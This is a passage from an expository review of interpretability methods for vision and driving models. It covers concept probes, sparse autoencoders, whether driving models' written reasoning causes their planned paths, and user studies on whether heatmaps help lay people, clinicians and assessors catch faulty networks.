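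An exact sum for one image may not predict the output when the image changes, because $W(x)$ changes too. Suppose a single unit has weights 0.6 for threshold markings and 0.8 for approach lights, and multiplies $w^{\top}x$ by the cosine between the input and the weights. In an image where the markings have strength 0.6 and the lights 0.8, the input and weights point the same way, so the cosine is 1 and the output is $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. With the lights off, $w^{\top}x$ is 0.36 but the cosine falls to 0.6, so the output is 0.216 rather than the 0.36 that the sum attributed to the markings.

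As with other heatmaps, the reader also can't tell which property of a highlighted region matters. For lamps, it could be the brightness, the spacing, or the dark gaps between them. Relying on different properties would lead to different failures, for instance at an airfield with dim lamps or an unusual layout. B-cos maps are in colour, which helps a little, but someone still has to edit the lamps in the image to find out which property matters.

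Some "self-explaining" models have less of the explanation built in than any of these. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, train a transformer to output a score for each image patch along with the label. The target scores come from human annotators or from a method such as SHAP or Grad-CAM. Predicting the scores saves time, since SHAP typically takes hundreds of model runs per image. The researchers report that the scores are faithful in their tests. But the network computes the label and the scores in parallel. The label doesn't depend on the scores, so they need the same checks as a post-hoc heatmap.

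### Concept directions in ordinary networks

If a company already has an accurate detector, its engineers may prefer to analyze its internals rather than replace it. TCAV did this with a linear boundary between images that do and don't contain a concept. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, developed the idea for car cameras. She points out that many safety requirements, such as "Eyes usually belong to an obstacle", use words that a detector doesn't output. A pedestrian detector has no output for eyes, so nobody can check this rule from its outputs alone.

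Her method attaches a small linear model to one of the detector's layers and trains it, on a few labelled images, to mark where the eyes are. The detector stays frozen. The small model's weights form a direction in the layer's activity that represents "eye". She adapted the earlier method Net2Vec to handle large detectors, high-resolution images and small parts of objects. To test her version, she created labels for two realistic driving datasets.

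An engineer can use these directions to check whether the detector represents the concepts that matter, whether similar concepts have similar directions, and whether a representation stays the same when an irrelevant property changes, such as a person's size. She can also build a readable substitute that predicts the detector's output from the concepts. The most practical application is probably a monitor that checks logical rules while the car is driving. Suppose that at some location the eye model gives 0.9 but the detector gives "pedestrian" only 0.2. Under one common definition, the rule "if eye, then pedestrian" then has a truth value of $1 - 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.3$, which is low enough to flag the frame. Schwalbe reports that this kind of check found a substantial share of errors.

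Her template for a safety argument distinguishes errors of simple generalisation, lack of robustness, and faulty internal logic. Concept analysis is meant to address faulty internal logic. The monitor doesn't depend on a strong claim about faithfulness, because it only has to catch errors, and engineers can count how many it catches.

A claim that the detector's logic is sound needs more evidence, because a linear model that finds "eye" in a layer shows that the information is there, not that later layers use it. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, in simulated scenes with and without a stationary obstacle in the lane. Given one scene of each kind, a linear decoder attached to the model's visual representation would pick out the one with the obstacle 99.8% of the time. Yet in every scene with the obstacle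 8 to 12 metres ahead, the model planned a path that ran into it.

### Pictures of units, and whether larger networks are easier to read

Concept directions find only what somebody has named, whereas pictures generated for single units can show a researcher a pattern she hadn't thought of. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested how far these pictures can be trusted. They added a few units to a trained network so that the image generated for a given unit showed whatever they chose, while the unit's response to ordinary photographs stayed the same. This is possible because generated images look so unlike photographs that a small circuit can tell the two apart and respond differently to each.

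A certification applicant is unlikely to go to such lengths, so their result for an untouched network matters more. In a widely studied convolutional network, generated images and photographs activated largely different sets of units through most of the layers, even when they ended up exciting the same final unit. The picture may therefore describe a route that real camera images don't take. They also prove that such pictures can't reliably reveal how a unit behaves unless one already knows a good deal about the kind of function it computes. (Bilodeau, of the impossibility theorem for attributions, is one of the researchers, and the argument is similar.)

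Photographs that strongly activate a unit avoid the problem of unnatural images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used both photographs and synthetic images in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. They gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, from 2014, and some of the most recent seemed harder. The nine networks differed in size, training data and architecture, so developers should not expect to make units readable just by moving to a larger model. The task is also fairly undemanding, since a participant can answer correctly by noticing that a unit responds to stripes, without knowing how it responds to faint ones.

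### Sparse autoencoders and SemanticLens

One reason that single units are hard to read is that many respond to several unrelated things, such as stripes and dog faces. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these. It is a small network trained on the activity $h$ of one layer, which it rewrites as a longer list $z$ of features and then reconstructs:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z$$

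Training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second makes most features zero for any one image. If training works, the stripes and the dog faces get separate entries in $z$, and an engineer can set one to zero, put the resulting $\hat{h}$ back into the network and see what changes.

That last step makes the approach attractive for certification, because it tests whether the network uses a feature, not just whether the feature is present. But the reconstruction is never perfect, and the analysis doesn't show what the network does with the missing part. The features can also depend on the training run. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found in *Archetypal SAE* that sparse autoencoders trained on the same kind of data could produce quite different sets of features, and they proposed a more stable version. An assessor given a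 list of 10,000 features should ask whether a second training run would have produced the same list.

*Mechanistic Understanding and Validation of Large AI Models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for searching a model's units or features by phrase. For each unit or feature, the tool collects the image patches that activate it most and feeds them to a second network, such as CLIP, which places images and text in a common space. The average position of the patches becomes the position of that unit or feature. An engineer can then type "approach lights" and get the units or features closest to the phrase.

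Engineers can also use the tool to audit a network. They list the concepts the network should and shouldn't use, and the tool compares both lists with the units that contribute most to a given label. For a skin cancer classifier, the researchers took the valid concepts from the rule dermatologists teach (asymmetry, border, colour and so on) and also searched for units tied to incidental features such as plasters.

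For the landing aid, an audit like this might find a unit for lamps that contributes heavily to "runway". Nobody would need to suspect the lamps beforehand, a requirement that caused difficulty for TCAV in the planted-shortcut experiments. The audit could still go wrong, because a unit's address depends on the few patches that activate it most, and the second network may not distinguish approach lights from street lamps. Each unit's contribution also comes from an attribution method, so the usual doubts about attribution apply. An audit that finds the lamps gives engineers something to test, but the tool would have to pass known-answer experiments before they could put much weight on a clean audit.

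### Driving models that put their reasons into words

The most readable explanations come from driving models called vision-language-action models, which write a sentence such as "slow down to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" before they plan a path. Readers need no training to understand the text, and an investigator could read it in the car's log.

NVIDIA makes a strong case in *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) that stated decisions should "directly condition or control" the trajectory. The model processes the camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short chain of causes, and then uses all of this to generate a path for about the next six seconds. NVIDIA also trained the model to make its text and path agree, and reports a 37% improvement in consistency.

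Early on, in his talk on driving models, Zablocki rated models that explain themselves in language as highly interpretable but not faithful. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) calls faithfulness the central challenge for such models and points out that a path can follow a piece of reasoning without being caused by it. The text is one of several inputs, and the model may learn in training to rely on the others.

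Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested this by training models with different inputs removed. They used about 50,000 driving situations. The full model received camera images, along with the car's speed, recent path and navigation goal as text. The open-loop test compares the plan with what a human driver did. In the closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the plan. These are the planning scores out of 100 for a three-second horizon.

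| Model | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text inputs and written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Images and text inputs, no reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Text inputs only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, no text inputs | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| First model, with the decision in its reasoning swapped for an incompatible one | 92.39 | 92.17 |

A model without visual input plans as well as one with it, and contradicting the written decision hardly affects planning. In another test, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recorded path. In every sample they inspected, one model still wrote correct reasoning, for example for a left turn, but planned a turn in the opposite direction, matching the false record.

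The scores probably reflect the test as much as the models. If a car can score 92 without seeing traffic lights, the test contains few situations where sight matters. Equal scores also don't prove that the models planned the same paths. The training text may also explain the results, because GPT-4.1 wrote it after being shown the path the human driver later took and asked to explain it. A model trained on such text learns to justify decisions already made, so it isn't surprising that its reasoning had little effect on its plans.

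### Editing the reasons of finished models

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, avoid most of these problems. They took four released models, edited the text that each had written, and measured how far the planned path moved. One edit deleted the text, another rewrote the decision ("nudge left" became "nudge right"), and a third negated it with a fixed template. As a control, they also paraphrased the text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the shift this caused. For scale, they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shift of the path in metres:

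| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

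For AutoVLA, having some text matters more than what the text states. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it, but this is weaker evidence against ORION than it seems, because its planner receives an internal summary and not the written words. Alpamayo-1.5 does respond to meaning. The edit with the largest effect had 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues treat this as weak, but a car without cameras is an extreme comparison. The same edit moved the end of the path 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which would be more than half the width of a typical lane if the shift were sideways.

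They also checked whether unedited text matches the path. When AutoVLA's text described a move to the left or right on DriveLM, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5, it did so in 71 of 155, slightly below chance. Some of the gap may come from the measure. Many of the moves in Alpamayo's text seem to be small nudges around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up on the right. A fairer test would measure the position within the lane. Even so, the median end points for Alpamayo's "left" and "right" moves differed by only one centimetre.

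AutoVLA's text predicts its direction well, but rewriting the text changes its path only a little. Something else, perhaps the navigation instruction, probably determines both the text and the direction. An assessor who only compared text with behaviour would rate AutoVLA as highly faithful and be wrong about what causes the turn.

In a further test, they used image-editing software to remove the object that the model had named, such as a stopped truck. The new text no longer mentioned the object, so the text does depend on the image. The path didn't always change with the text. In one example, the text changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, but the path stayed about the same. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

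Other evidence for Alpamayo-1.5 is mixed. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, gave it contradictory reasons and found no change in its path, but only in one scene. Their main study asked 13 models more than 7,000 questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have gone if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to accuracy in predicting the car's path ($r = -0.1$). With 13 models, that correlation is very uncertain. It also compares models with one another and doesn't show what happens inside any of them. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, while the general model it was built on reached 70.6%, so training for driving may have damaged its ability to answer such questions. (The benchmark counts answers it can't parse as wrong, which could account for part of the drop.)

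### When the text demands a stop

The obstacle experiments by Cercola and colleagues concern braking, where a mismatch is most dangerous. Across all the distances they tested at their first set of simulated sites, 58.1% of the paths Alpamayo-1.5 planned ran into the obstacle. In one comparison, they turned a stopped vehicle eight metres ahead from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of texts in which the car had to stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by 0.41 metres. They count this only as supporting evidence, because turning the vehicle changes the image as well as the text. When they swapped the text on 120 recorded drives and left the images unchanged, the swap affected the car's forward motion less than changing any other input they tested. Removing the record of the car's recent motion had by far the largest effect.

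So the car mostly keeps its current speed. This looks fine in recordings of ordinary driving, where only 2.5% of planned paths touched a stationary object, because human drivers rarely get into situations where they must brake hard for one. But in simulations reconstructed from real drives, the researchers stopped a vehicle that had been driving ahead, and the car hit it in 13 of 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a collision.

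The model could have braked in those 24 scenes, since collisions fell to zero when the researchers added a penalty for paths that overlap the obstacle, without retraining anything. They then replaced the obstacle's exact position with an estimate read from the model's own visual representation. At simulated sites not used to develop the estimate, a penalty based on it cut the share of paths that hit the obstacle from 65.0% to 11.7%. Reading out an internal concept was therefore useful as a safety device, much as in Schwalbe's monitors, even though the same information poorly predicted what the unmodified model would do.

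*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. An annotator compared the reasoning texts from two versions of Alpamayo, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after, in 200 scenes. The later version often planned better paths even where its text was no better, or worse. To try to reduce the mismatch between reasoning and action, the researchers trained a model with a critic that checks each link from image to description, justification, decision and path. On the kind of measure the critic uses, faithfulness was 4% higher than with existing training for consistency. In artificially altered scenes, the model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading alternative.

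Foutter and colleagues state that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model can produce perfectly consistent text yet compute its path without using that text. Training for consistency may then make an assessor's job harder, because it removes visible contradictions that would have been a warning.

Zablocki's method, GIFT, explains a vision model in words without relying on the model's own account. It starts from pairs of images in which a small change reverses the model's answer. One language model describes the changes, and another proposes general rules from the descriptions. Software then edits new images to test each rule. In one example, a classifier decides whether a car can turn right, and its makers had deliberately flawed it so that obstacles on the left also counted. GIFT proposed "dense traffic in left lane" as a reason, and adding or removing such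 traffic had an effect of 47% on a scale where 100% is a perfect causal effect. The same list included other proposals, such as a wet road, and a reader could not have ranked them by how sensible they sounded.

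## Experiments on the people who must understand explanations

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. If the landing aid's heatmaps are to count as evidence for certification, an assessor who studies them should judge the network better than one who doesn't. Researchers can test this by giving explanations to only some people and comparing how well the two groups do a task. The result can depend on the task, because an explanation that helps people predict a network's answers may not help them notice when an answer is wrong.

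### Predicting the network's answers

An assessor who approves a network is in effect predicting how it will behave on untested images. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heatmaps help people make such predictions. They recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed screening.

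Each participant studied 15 images in three sessions of five, with the network's answer beside each image. Most also saw a heatmap for each image. After each session, participants predicted the network's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. A control group saw heatmaps that marked only the eye-catching parts of each image and did not depend on the network.

There were three tasks. One network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that people can't separate by shape, so participants had to notice details such as the veins. The third often confused two kinds of fox, the kit fox and the red fox. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the answers on display were wrong, so participants who simply named the animal would do badly. These are the percentages of correct predictions in the last test:

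| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the network | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Input × gradient | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |

Over all three tests, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped with the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

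The husky result is some of the best evidence that heatmaps can expose a shortcut to people who weren't told about it. It is more encouraging than the user study on planted shortcuts, where heatmaps mostly made people lukewarm about the faulty network. But this shortcut was easy to see, since a heatmap that highlights the snow around a wolf needs little interpretation.

A heatmap might highlight the ears of both foxes, but heatmaps don't show which property of a region matters. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two labels looked, and found that heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more similar. That pattern is plausible, but it comes from only three tasks and could have other causes. Runways and taxiways are both paved strips with painted lines, so a heatmap that highlights the paint wouldn't show whether the landing aid can tell them apart.

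The researchers also compared each method's usefulness (accuracy relative to the group without heatmaps) with its result in the deletion test. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. Some methods that did best on deletion were among the least useful in the two tasks where heatmaps helped.

This could mean that faithful heatmaps aren't necessarily useful, or that the deletion test measures faithfulness poorly. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, but the second is quite likely given the problems removal tests have with filling in removed pixels. In either case, a good deletion score doesn't show that an assessor will learn anything from the heatmap. Testing people directly cost about $50 per method and task in this study, which is cheap compared with most certification work.

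(Colin and colleagues also write that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The control group did do worse with the huskies and the foxes, but slightly better with the leaves.)

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A pilot cares less about how the network behaves in general than about whether the outline on the display is correct. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied this kind of judgement with 950 people, also from Mechanical Turk, in 19 studies of 50 each. It covered Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Most of the images were of birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanations.

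In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right:

| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions that people judged right | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that people judged right | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |

For Grad-CAM, the ratio of the two figures is 1.08, so a participant's approval provides almost no evidence that the network is right. If a network is right 90% of the time, a participant finding its heatmap convincing raises that probability to only 90.7%.

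Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations engender trust even in incorrect predictions. Their results show that trust in incorrect predictions was high, but not that explanations raised it, because no group judged predictions without explanations. (With the species names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to go on.)

In a harder task, participants saw four possible labels, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the network's own answer was right, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps chose correctly 71.2% of the time, compared with 54.5% for ProtoPNet, 45.6% for BagNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree. When the network was wrong, accuracy with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%. The heatmaps still carried some information in those cases, since people could identify the label the network had chosen 53.6% of the time, but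 they didn't help people see that the network's choice was wrong.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) disputes HIVE's results for prototype models, objecting that HIVE hid the models' activation values and grouped the prototypes by label, which isn't how many such models work. It also considers fine-grained ratings of vague concepts unreliable. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found the originals overwhelming; ProtoTree, for instance, has 511 decision nodes. The objection is a fair criticism of the scores, but it doesn't help a company whose assessors can't follow the full explanation either.

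Participants still liked explanations. For a high-risk use such as driving, they wanted a model without explanations to be 10.9 percentage points more accurate, on average, before they would choose it over one with explanations. Someone with that preference might pick a model with explanations that is right 85% of the time over one without them that is right 95%, and so accept three times as many errors.

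These participants weren't bird experts, and they knew far less about birds than an assessor knows about runways. The natural next step is to test people who know the subject.

### Decisions by clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues reported the most informative trial of this kind in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Their participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

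Clinicians judged two cases alone, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw a model's predictions for six more. Three of the predictions came from a sound model and three from a model with a deliberate bias. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see heatmaps as well. The table shows the change from the baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

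| | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

When clinicians used the biased model, heatmaps improved their accuracy by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may therefore have undone more than half of the model's harm or made it slightly worse. They didn't undo all of it, because clinicians with heatmaps still did much worse than they had without the model.

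The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented it as a pneumonia detector. Its heatmaps highlighted bones outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

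This weakens any safety case that relies on users to spot faults from heatmaps. The heatmaps pointed to the fault, and the clinicians had the medical knowledge to recognise it. An assessor is in a somewhat better position, because the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient and saw only three cases from biased models. An assessor could look at 200 heatmaps from one model together and would probably notice that they kept highlighting bones.

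Expertise doesn't reliably protect people from bad suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The supposed AI was right about the first ten, to establish credibility, and wrong about 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when its suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

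Results were better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, compared with 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without the AI. The study had only nine readers, and each percentage comes from 30 readings.

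In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that used examples or concepts were associated with improvements in both opinions and decisions. The reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

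In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave heatmaps the lowest average satisfaction score of the techniques they tried. One complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions". Others noted that the heatmaps focused on obvious anatomy and neglected the borders between structures, where cutting is most dangerous.

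### Why people accept wrong answers

A common explanation for over-reliance is that people take a heatmap on the right object as proof of correct reasoning. Suppose the landing aid outlines a taxiway by mistake, and its heatmap highlights the pavement inside the outline. The pilot might conclude that the outline is right because the network based it on the runway. This assumes that the heatmap shows what the network used, and that a network using the right part of the image reaches the right conclusion. The second assumption can fail even when the heatmap is perfectly faithful; a network that mistakes a benign lump for a cancer may well have used the part of the image that shows the lump.

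The experiments give this account only partial support. In HIVE, people's confidence in a prediction was almost uncorrelated with how well the heatmap fell on the object. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps that were plainly in the wrong place did little to reduce people's reliance on the model, and the biased model did most of its harm even when people saw no heatmap. A simpler account is that people tend to accept the model's answer and give the heatmap little weight. If that's right, over-reliance comes mainly from the model's answer, and heatmaps fail to correct it.

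A solution would have to get people to check the AI's answer, which they are more likely to do when checking is quick. When the AI marks a suspected aneurysm, a radiologist can judge that spot much faster than she could search the whole scan. But when the AI finds nothing, she has to do the full search to check its answer.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) compared 51 participants' answers with an independent radiologist standard. In every case of over-reliance that remained after this comparison, the participant had accepted the AI's failure to detect a real abnormality.

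The same study shows how much measured over-reliance depends on the labels. The rate was 15.6% with the original labels on all 50 images, and 7.8% with the independent standard on the 27 unambiguous ones. Based on the published counts, about half of the drop came from excluding the ambiguous images and half from correcting labels, since some participants counted as over-reliant under the original labels had answered correctly.

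Explanations can also make checking easier by using terms that the reader already works with. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched software direct simulated traffic and highlight the aircraft relevant to its decisions. They noticed that one program treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk, although the speed difference was only 12 knots, which one controller called "basically nothing". They concluded that the program was too cautious. The software wasn't a vision model, and the study collected comments without measuring whether decisions improved, but it shows experts using an explanation to find a fault.

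Another approach is to make people stop and think. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research from 2021 in which people often deferred to an AI, even when it was wrong, unless the interface prompted them to deliberate. For example, a hospital could ask a radiologist for her own reading before showing her the AI's.

It also cites Prinster and colleagues (2024), who found that radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice when explanations referred to features in the image than when they used prototypes. The effect on their trust was largely unconscious, so a developer can't find out whether explanations cause over-reliance just by asking users.

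A heatmap rarely helps the pilot check the landing aid's outline. On a clear day, she can check it more quickly by looking out of the window than by interpreting a heatmap. In fog, a heatmap over the camera image gives her nothing independent to check the outline against.

### One heatmap, several questions

Even an attentive reader can take a heatmap as the answer to a question it doesn't address. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, sort the questions along two lines. A question can concern one answer by itself or compare it with an alternative, and it can concern a narrow class or a broad group:

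| | Narrow class | Broad group |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Why a sports car? | Why a car? |
| Comparison | Why a sports car and not a convertible? | Why a car and not a truck? |

Other questions are mixed, such as why the network predicted "sports car" rather than any other class of car. Ordinary Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients heatmaps answer the question in the top left cell.

The answers can differ a great deal for the same network and image. Suppose the landing aid has separate scores for "runway" and "taxiway", and SHAP gives these attributions (the numbers are invented):

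| Region | "Runway" | "Taxiway" | "Runway" minus "taxiway" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paved strip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Threshold markings | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The usual heatmap for "runway" is brightest on the pavement, but the choice between the two labels depends entirely on the markings. A pilot who wants to be sure that she isn't lining up with a taxiway needs the last column. A single heatmap can't show both the second column and the last, because the pavement would have to be bright for one and dark for the other.

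Elisha and colleagues propose four scores for testing heatmaps against these questions. To test a comparison between two classes, the tester runs a deletion test but records the gap between the network's outputs for those classes. The researchers applied the four scores to ten explanation methods and four networks, and found that the heatmaps were better for broad groups than for narrow classes. That conclusion is doubtful because the four scores measure different quantities and aren't on a common scale.

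The paper's title calls its taxonomy "human aligned", but the paper reports no experiment on people. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) gives some idea of how people might respond. Its participants supervised a system that steers ships away from collisions and explained its manoeuvre by comparing it with an alternative. They said the comparisons helped them understand the system, but their answers also suggested a higher workload. That would be a problem for busy users, and interviewees in the certification study complained that experts lacked the time to look at explanations.

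Labelling each heatmap with the question it answers might not be enough. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study in clinical genetics, participants saw both heatmaps and relevance scores for regions of the face. Their ratings of the two were strongly correlated, and they used the two names interchangeably in their comments.

### Developers, assessors, operators and investigators

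The rules for aviation, medicine and high-risk AI name many audiences for explanations, but researchers have tested explanations on only some of these groups. Most of the evidence concerns lay people and clinicians.

**Developers** have the most to gain from explanations. The husky experiment shows that heatmaps can reveal a visible shortcut to people with far less expertise than developers. Developers can also test each shortcut that a heatmap suggests, so a false lead does little harm. They should expect less help when two labels differ only in fine detail, as with the foxes.

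None of these experiments tested **assessors**, the people who examine systems for certification. *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026) comes closest. It asked six people to look for weaknesses in object detectors using explanations shown in augmented reality, which overlays information on the user's view of a real scene. Five of the six rated their knowledge of machine learning as advanced or expert. The study was exploratory, and six people are too few to show how many weaknesses an assessor would find this way.

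Researchers could run a proper trial by giving assessors files on a set of networks, some with known shortcuts, and randomly choosing which assessors also get heatmaps. They would then measure the share of faulty networks each group approves and the share of sound ones it rejects. It would be sensible to give a third group more test results instead of heatmaps, to see which is the better use of an assessor's limited time. Finding enough assessors would probably be the hardest part.

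**Operators** have been studied mainly in medicine, where the best trial gives little reason to expect a heatmap to protect them from a faulty network. There is much less evidence about pilots and drivers. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) put eight pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit, but it tested guidance that adapts to the pilot, not explanations of a network's output. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) considers what people want to know about the decisions of autonomous vehicles. Neither shows whether a heatmap would help a pilot reject a wrong outline.

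The experiments didn't include **accident investigators** either. The closest to their work is the fox experiment, in which Colin and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people understand failures. None of the six heatmap methods helped. But the participants had a few minutes, fifteen training images and no access to the network. An investigator could spend weeks rerunning the network on altered images, and wouldn't have to rely on a heatmap to explain the failure.

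## Systems in use, and whether tested performance can replace explanation

Outside controlled experiments, explanations have exposed shortcuts that nobody planted. Two cases are especially well documented. In one, a heatmap revealed that an image classifier was recognising horses by a copyright tag. In the other, chest X-ray models seemed to detect COVID-19, but tests on images from other hospitals revealed a problem, and heatmaps then helped identify it.

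### The copyright tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs labelled for 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older statistical summary of an image's local patterns. Both were very accurate on the test images.

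The researchers then computed heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. On some horse photographs, the deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

Editing the images confirmed the finding. Without the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, while the deep network's hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

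Ordinary testing had missed the problem because the test images came from the same collection, so the tag helped there too. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the classifier to miss horses in real-world images, but they did not measure a drop in accuracy. Since four fifths of the horse images had no tag, the classifier must also have used other cues. Accuracy on new photographs might therefore have dropped only moderately, and a tester could easily have blamed the drop on harder pictures.

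The deep network had also learned a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 labels by hand. The network accepts only square images, so the software padded the others at the edges. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it.

They found it with a method called SpRAy, which computes a heatmap for every image with a given label and groups similar heatmaps together, so a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. For horses, SpRAy found four groups. The Fisher vector classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, the tag in upright photographs in another, the tag in wide photographs in a third, and hurdles and other riding equipment in the fourth. For aeroplanes, one group of the deep network's heatmaps concentrated on the borders. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's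 output.

An assessor who receives a hundred heatmaps for the landing aid could miss a shortcut in the same way, especially one that affects only some of the images. Grouping the heatmaps would help, but she would still have to recognise that a group looks wrong.

### The COVID-19 models

Early in the pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere.

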